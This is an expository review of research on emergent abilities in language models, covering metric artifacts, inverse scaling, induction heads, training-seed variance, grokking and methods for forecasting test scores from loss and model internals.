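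The case for a threshold is strongest for the two exams. RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning, which suggests that the delay on the exams was not just the time the models needed to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which could hide steady improvement on solutions with several steps.

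They also found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than leaping. They acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. Later training, such as instruction tuning, can improve scores on these tests without lowering pretraining loss.

Some independent evidence supports the general idea. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes small transformers that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their context. The larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but most sizes learned it at nearly the same pretraining loss. The smallest model was an exception in one condition.

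### Tasks that get worse before they get better

In the simple model behind the metric argument, larger AI models are always more likely to produce the right token. On some tasks they become less likely to do so, at least over some range of sizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find such tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven prize tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger ones. With a single demonstration in the prompt, the curve on every task became either U-shaped or flat.

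A likely cause is an easier task that resembles the real one. Wu and Lo give the example of an MMLU question about where heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave it an average probability of 18%, less than guessing would, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. A very small model guesses. A somewhat larger one can apply some physics but misses the negation, so it does worse than chance. Only a model that handles both gets the question right.

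An average score can look flat while the results behind it are changing. Wu and Lo divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly models had done on them below the scale at which the overall score jumps. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then began to rise again at about the scale of the jump. Until then, gains on one set of questions had roughly cancelled losses on the other.

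Some of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. A question that small models do badly on partly by chance goes into the hard group, and larger models will tend to do better on it even if they are no more capable. Sorting the questions by one set of models' results and plotting another set's results would test this. The heat question suggests that at least part of the effect is real, because the wrong answer is the one a model would give if it ignored the negation.

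Performance can also get worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a prompt injection test, in which the text a model is supposed to process contains an instruction it should ignore. Performance improved with scale at first and then declined. A forecast from the smaller models would have been wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size, and a continuous metric would not have fixed that.

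### What the metric argument defeats

After Schaeffer and colleagues' work, a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is no longer good evidence on its own that something changed suddenly inside a model, and a score of zero is not good evidence that a small model lacks an ability. Each of Wei and colleagues' 67 BIG-bench jumps therefore needs a closer look before it can count as a sudden change. Some, like the Persian questions, were probably steady improvement, and others may have been noise.

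The argument does not establish that every ability improves smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats a strong version of it, in which the underlying measures follow a smooth, predictable power law. That version does not hold for MMLU, where two groups using different models and slightly different scores found that performance stayed near chance and then rose, or for tasks where performance gets worse before it gets better. There is good evidence that the rate of improvement changes with scale for a few tasks, but not that performance jumps with nothing in between, partly because developers rarely train enough sizes of model to rule out a steep but continuous rise.

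The argument also leaves most of the practical problem of prediction unsolved. A smooth score helps forecasters only if they choose it in advance, know how it relates to the kind of success they care about, and have reason to think its trend will continue in models larger than those tested.

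## Why abilities appear abruptly and at different times

Researchers can find out when a model gains an ability, and how quickly, by testing successive checkpoints, the copies of its weights that developers save during training. Scores from finished models of different sizes cannot show how any one of them gained an ability. The best-known case studied this way is induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

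### A sudden change early in training

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A loss 0.4 lower means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed during the same period, which is perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training.

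The change was big enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and better in-context learning might have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, so that induction heads no longer depended on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed substantial in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. The evidence is weaker for large models, where there were only 15 checkpoints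 to compare.

### Slow at first, then fast

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might learn such a skill suddenly. In the paper's simplest task, the model gets a sequence of T random vectors, each a list of d numbers, and the right answer depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn which vector to use and how to compute the answer from it.

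At first it attends equally to every position, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what it sees. The weights that turn this vector into an answer therefore improve very slowly. Attention does not improve at all until they do, since looking in the right place is no help to a model that cannot use what is there. Once both have improved a little, each speeds up the other and the loss drops sharply. In the simplified model, the wait before the drop is

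time = (√d · T / 2) × ln(ε√d · T)

where ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the length of the sequence doubles the wait. Repeating the relevant vector B times shortens it by a factor of about B.

An induction head takes longer to form because two layers have to learn which positions to attend to. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that this time grows with the square of the context length. In their task, the context is a list of items, each followed by its label, and the model must give the label of one item when that item appears again.

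Untrained attention averages over the whole list of N items, so the right label makes up about 1/N of the result. The output weights begin to use it after a time proportional to N. The second layer then has to learn to match the repeated item with the label that followed it. To do this, it needs information about which item came before each label, which the untrained first layer supplies at a strength of only about 1/N. The two weak signals multiply, so this step takes a time proportional to N². The first layer then learns quickly. For long lists, ten times as many items should therefore mean a wait about a hundred times as long.

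The proof applies to a simplified network with three adjustable numbers, all starting at zero, and to inputs that have nothing in common. Zucchet and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary small transformers, in which the wait grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25.

Natural text is kinder to long contexts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text and fitted the formula

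updates before induction heads form = K / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences the model processes per weight update, C is the number of tokens in each sequence, and K is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates needed to form induction heads by about 35%, but each update covers twice as many tokens, so the model must process about 30% more tokens in total. This delay is far smaller than the square law suggests.

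One reason is that longer passages contain more repeated word pairs, which reward copying. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The repetition also has to help predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which a tenth of the tokens came at a point where an earlier pair could repeat. Induction heads formed when the pair did repeat at least 30% of the time, but not when it repeated 10% or 20% of the time.

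The timing did not differ significantly across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and it was very similar across three random seeds. An ability can evidently appear suddenly but at a consistent time across runs.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Induction heads visibly change the loss curve because they help with all kinds of text. Most skills help with far fewer tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) suggests that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many sudden gains, each too small to see.

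They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of tokens that call for the k-th quantum follows a power law:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

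L_n = a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The loss falls smoothly as n, the number of quanta learned, grows, and the curve has the same shape as a scaling law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, so the loss falls with size at the same rate.

Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. At that value, the 1,000th quantum would matter for roughly one token in 22,000, so a model could learn it suddenly with almost no change in its average loss.

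To show that the mechanism can work, the researchers built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned most subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Since the researchers designed the data to fit the theory, this shows only that scaling laws *can* arise this way.

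The evidence from real text is mixed. On some tokens, Pythia's loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta at once. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one training run per size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from first principles, but in its model networks learn many of the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

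Other work has found sudden gains inside loss curves that look smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples whose loss fell at the same times, the groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as the tens digit. They then split each example's loss according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving, which also revealed the skill of carrying. One example can depend on both skills, and its total loss had combined the two improvements, hiding the one in carrying.

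Skills that appear at different times might still appear in a regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks at different times but in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic much later. They usually learned combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after learning the component tasks.

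The order was no longer consistent when Liu and colleagues instead measured the point at which each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. Some of the agreement may therefore come from tasks on which every model does badly, since models reach a fixed score on these late or never. The regular order may help predict what a model will learn next, but it is of little use for predicting when.

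### Two hundred runs of the same model

Researchers usually plot one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size, identical except for the random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested them on 40-digit numbers. (The models wrote their answers backwards and had markers to help them line up the digits, which makes long addition easier to learn.)

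At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. When Zhao and colleagues followed one seed number across sizes, some seeds gave a steadily rising curve and others a sudden jump. A seed number has no real connection from one size to the next, so each curve was just a different series of random draws.

A run counted as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums right. As models got wider or deeper, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from low to high at one size, which has to happen when successful runs begin to outnumber failed ones.

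An invented example shows what this does to an ordinary scaling graph. Suppose a successful run always scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Chance of success (%) | Average over many runs (%) | One possible series of single runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 47.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 64.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 81.5 | 90 |

The average rises by the same amount at every step, but a team that trained one model of each size would see a single jump from 5% to 90% about 57% of the time. In most other cases, the scores would go up and down. If the team repeated the experiment, the jump could easily appear at a different model size.

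In the real experiment, highly successful runs appeared abruptly when models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in much larger models, so a single series of runs could badly overstate how large a model has to be.

Exact-match scoring might have created the two groups, in line with the argument that some jumps exist only in the metric. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token of each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. They used the highest loss because an average over 40 digits would have hidden a single badly predicted digit. The runs still formed two groups on this continuous measure, which answers the metric argument fairly well for this task.

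The same experiment on counting may explain some cases in which performance gets worse before it gets better. As models got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

To test a real language model, Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures.

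| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing gives 25%, so the group near 0% had failed to produce valid answers. Here too the split also appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answer, and was statistically significant. The same runs' losses on ordinary training text formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. With 1.5 billion parameters and 10% MMLU data, every run scored about 25% or more.

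This result is narrow because the runs differed mainly in whether they learned the multiple-choice format, though the better ones also recovered some knowledge. Most of each model also came from the same original pretraining, so the experiment cannot show how much 80 models trained from scratch would differ.

In a third experiment, the failed runs had learned the wrong rule. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move the first auxiliary to the front. Only the first rule gives a correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most runs with six layers got nearly all such sentences right, but some got nearly all wrong.

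### The same ability at different steps

Chance affects both whether and when a model learns a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with each size trained from ten random seeds. They looked for the first checkpoint at which a model's most likely next token was correct. One prompt listed a string of digits and then repeated all but the last. Others required the model to repeat a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out from a sentence about John and Mary which name should come next.

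All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million eventually learned to complete the string of digits, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at widely different training steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed low for most of the time before a model learned the task, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump did not depend on pass-or-fail scoring.

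To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then gave the prompt to the first successful checkpoint and recorded which tokens each attention head attended to. They ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to attend to those tokens. They then imposed the patterns for the 16 heads that had made the most difference, all at once. This closed most of the gap in performance, so the ability appeared a checkpoint early. Two of the heads for the string of digits were familiar types, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

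The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the right information once it attended to the right place. The experiment shows that attention was what the model lacked just before it succeeded, but it may have lacked other things long before that. After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so they can't show whether a jump took ten steps or several hundred.

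The same skill also appeared at different times depending on the prompt used to test it, so Baherwani and colleagues mostly used one prompt per skill. An average over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than their graphs do.

Aoyama and colleagues had found that model size and random seed had little effect on when induction heads form. This is consistent with Baherwani's experiments, where simple word repetition also came early, even in small models. Models seem to learn the basic copying circuit easily, and luck matters more for skills that need a rarer arrangement of heads.

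### Searching for the right positions

Because nobody knows exactly which parts of ordinary text a model should use, Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known answer. The model is given 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Each output digit is 1 if three particular input digits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the fifth output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0 because there are two ones. The three positions for each output stay fixed throughout a training run, and the model has to learn them.

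Finding only two of the three positions doesn't help predict the answer, because the third digit is equally likely to leave the answer unchanged or reverse it. This makes parity hard for a method that learns by small improvements. There are 560 ways to choose three positions from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32. In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. Baherwani and colleagues closely examined one of these steps, which occurred when two attention heads together identified the positions for one output digit.

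The model easily learned to use one digit or all of them, and had the most trouble when about half mattered. This fits the number of possible choices, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions from 16 but only one way to choose all 16. With 32 input digits, the model could learn almost nothing except those two extremes within 10,000 steps.

Combining the digits was easy by comparison. When eight of 16 digits mattered, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but a model learned the task in under 1,000 when Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the correct positions.

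A second task used rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The pattern is very simple, but with rows of 512 cells the models learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. Helping the models attend to the right cells cut the initial delay to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately, so more heads mean more chances of finding the pattern. That would help explain why larger models gain abilities sooner and more reliably, but it remains a hypothesis. The tasks also have fixed positions for the relevant information, whereas a head in a language model often has to find the right positions by their content.

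The difficulty may also be partly specific to transformers. MLP-Mixer, a different kind of network that combines positions using the same weights for every input, learned the parity task about ten times faster but did worse on the coloured cells.

Training data can also make an ability appear sooner. In Zucchet and colleagues' version of the item-and-label task, repeating items within a context made the ability appear up to four times sooner. But too much repetition taught the model shortcuts, such as choosing the most common label, that failed on ordinary lists.

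### Grokking

A network can also learn its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of results from simple mathematical operations. The networks soon got the training examples right but were no better than chance on the rest of the table. Much later, in some cases, their accuracy on the rest rose from chance to perfect. The smaller the training set, the longer this took.

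The training loss drops when induction heads form. In grokking, however, the training loss is already low before the model generalizes, so the change appears only in tests on new examples.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is low at any size above a certain point, but loss on new examples is low only within a limited range. A network that starts with large weights can memorize its examples quickly and then take a long time to reach the range where it generalizes. They used this idea to produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from mathematical tasks. Grokking thus depends heavily on the training setup. It is also an imperfect model of pretraining, where much of the text appears only once and the network has less opportunity to memorize it first.

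### Models that are trained only once

Nobody can afford to train a leading model 200 times, so these studies used smaller ones. Baherwani's largest model had 410 million parameters. Zhao's had 1.5 billion, and most of its weights were not random at the start. Liu and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they had only one run of each model and about 20 checkpoints per run.

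This makes some famous jumps hard to interpret. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, for example, comes from comparing one model with 13 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. With other random seeds, the smaller model might have added well, or the larger one poorly. There is no particular evidence for this, but one training run per size cannot rule it out.

Luck probably matters little for whether today's largest models learn simple skills, since larger models learned more reliably in most of these experiments. It may matter more for the hardest things a new model can do, because the chance of learning those may still be well below 100%. These abilities are also more complicated than copying digits. An ability that draws on many separate skills might vary less between training runs, because good and bad luck average out, or it might vary more, because a single missing skill can spoil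 the result. We can't tell which from experiments that test one skill at a time.

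## How well new abilities can be forecast

A developer that can afford to train a leading model only once would like to know beforehand what it will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explained why this is difficult. Scaling laws predict very well a model's average loss on a broad range of text. But any single task accounts for a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change quickly without much effect on the average. The paper compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

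"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. One is GPT-3's three-digit addition. Another is the performance of DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a test made up of four-option exam questions. Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. The third is code writing by Google's models. The share of correct programs barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size next doubled.

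Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was risky. Predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so companies keep building them, but a larger model may have a harmful ability that tests on smaller models did not detect.

### From computation to loss to score

The most widely used forecasting method first predicts a model's loss from the size of the training run, then its test score from that loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it on two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computation needed for the two large ones.

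They fitted the small models' losses with the same formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss. Here, however, the loss came only from the text of the right answers to a test's questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss to accuracy:

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets its steepness, and a and b fix its upper and lower ends. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers put its size and number of training tokens into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

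The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four tests, including MMLU, and off by about 4 points on average across all eight. Predicting accuracy from model size and data in one step gave an average error of more than 30 points.

MMLU is one of the tests on which accuracy stays at chance until a threshold in pretraining loss. Bhagia and colleagues did not predict this threshold, because they used an easier format that avoids it. They measured the model's loss on the text of each answer separately and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Small models improve steadily in this format, whereas choosing the right letter from a list takes several billion parameters. The set of eight tests also excluded two others whose scores were especially noisy.

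Forecasters can use noise to judge which predictions to distrust. Forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to have larger errors on tests where a small model's loss varied more from one late checkpoint to the next, with a correlation of 0.82.

### Why test scores resist prediction

Rylan Schaeffer, who had earlier argued that metrics create many apparent jumps, also looked for the step at which a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total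 for all the options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40% will answer correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets the whole 60%. The probabilities of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude among cases in which the right answer was equally probable.

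Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such variations don't cancel out over many questions. On some tests they evidently cancel well enough, because Bhagia and colleagues' two-stage MMLU forecast for the smaller OLMo model used only the loss on right answers and had a relative error of just 1.3%. Wrong answers may explain why forecasts fail, but simply adding them to the formula did not help here. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that took wrong answers into account, the error rose to 18.3%.

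Clean relationships between loss and score are also less common than the successful forecasts suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

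That percentage depends partly on how researchers run the tests. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used more answer choices and differed in other details. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a study whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one reading test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on the C4 dataset, but the order reversed when researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

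Forecasts may also be wrong because the small models were badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the pretraining loss follows a scaling law in models with as few as 4 million parameters. But they had to try 256 combinations of training settings to estimate it accurately, and with 4 or 16 they could not see it. Larger models are easier to tune. About 28% of random settings came close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 8% at 4 million. A team that uses poor settings throughout could therefore mistake larger models' lower sensitivity to settings for a benefit of scale. Better tuning should help with predicting loss, the first stage of a forecast, but it does not make the relationship between loss and scores more regular.

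### Forecasts from published models

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models for each forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so computation alone predicts ability poorly across families.

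They therefore took each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to three numbers. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within each family, the first number rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. To predict performance on a new task, they fitted

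score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three numbers for a model, and the βs and α are constants for the task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. The method worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and questions in Persian, even though most of the weaker models did poorly on them. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but continuous curves. The method also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on multi-step tests of acting as an agent. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

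This is strong evidence that abilities rise together, but it is less useful for forecasting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. Before training, a developer would have to predict those scores too, which adds another source of error.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining. They collected results for about 7,000 models, including many that developers had trained further after pretraining. At each level of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. For 10²⁴ operations, this score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

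To see whether these limits last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models kept exceeding the limit in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Further training after pretraining also adds a lot to models' abilities in these areas. Pretraining computation is therefore a poor basis for long-term forecasts of the skills that developers are working hardest to improve by other means. The limits were also tested only at amounts of computation that both periods covered, so the results provide little evidence about much larger models.

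### Helping small models to succeed

All these methods have trouble when every available model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training small models on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and that more training examples move this threshold further. They modelled accuracy as flat until the threshold and rising in a straight line after it:

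accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the threshold, B is accuracy before the threshold and A is the slope after it. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the threshold as E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, only a handful, to make a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

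The forecasts matched the results from larger models to within 0.1 in loss on all four tests. The table shows how much more computation the first successful models used than the models used to make the earliest accurate forecast.

| Test | What it measures | Computation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
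| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, but an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta released no Llama 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters.

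A newer method gives small models help during the test instead of extra training. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, they added a stronger model's logits to the small model's at each token. They then fitted one curve to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

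C is the logarithm of the model's computation or size, and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is a minimum score, and L and U are the curve's lower and upper ends. C and H are added in the formula, so extra help can substitute for extra scale there. Setting H to zero and C to a larger model's value gives the forecast.

In one series of models, those trained with at most 10²⁰ operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. From these models, with the stronger model's logits as hints, the method predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

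Variation between random seeds mattered here too. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run at each scale in that series instead of averaging several, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Their main comparisons also left out families in which even the largest model scored zero. A standard curve predicts those cases easily, but including them would show whether hints ever lead to false forecasts of success.

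Both methods need suitable examples to train on or worked solutions to reveal. These are easy to find for school mathematics but may not exist for a harmful task that nobody has yet carried out.

### Forecasts during training

A developer can also update its forecast once training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 144 earlier training runs to train a small network to extend a model's accuracy curves from the first fifth of its run. The network also received the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, since an average loss doesn't show which tokens the model predicts well. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for forecasts from S-shaped curves, even though those forecasts used the model's true future loss.

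The network also gave a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the real scores, and they contained 77.6%. But a low average error is only weak evidence that the network can predict abilities that appear suddenly. Most scores change slowly, so a forecaster could miss every jump and still do well on average.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the jump itself. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each learned to copy from earlier text by forming induction heads. These heads rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so Howe used the formation of that head as an early warning.

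Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Howe's forecast intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the step at which copying appeared in all 15 held-out runs.

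He then publicly committed to the rule before training new models. It was right for all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and for nine of ten in a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in six further runs that he designed to prevent copying from developing.

Howe next made a language in which the previous token was useful whether or not the model learned to copy. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the alarm went off every time. He fixed this by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's predictions. The combined alarm gave no false warnings in either kind of language. In ten runs where copying did develop, it correctly ranked the runs by when that happened and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

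The original 975-step rule also failed at other learning rates. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, and a version of this rule passed another blind test on five runs.

This is good evidence that a sudden ability can be predicted from a model's internals, at least when researchers already know which component comes first. Induction heads are one of the very few cases where they do. Nobody knows, for example, which circuit would precede skill at breaking into computer networks. The experiments also relied on many small models, including some that could never learn the skill, while a leading developer has one large run and nothing to compare it with. Without that comparison, a developer could not tell a useful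 precursor from one that often appears without the ability following, as the false alarms in the artificial language show.

### A steady index and a sudden break-in

Forecasts of the overall ability of leading models have held up fairly well. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 data insight reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that the model had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, which was only about two months old. At the earlier pace, a five-point rise would have taken over four months. One model is not enough to establish a faster trend, but a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been too low.

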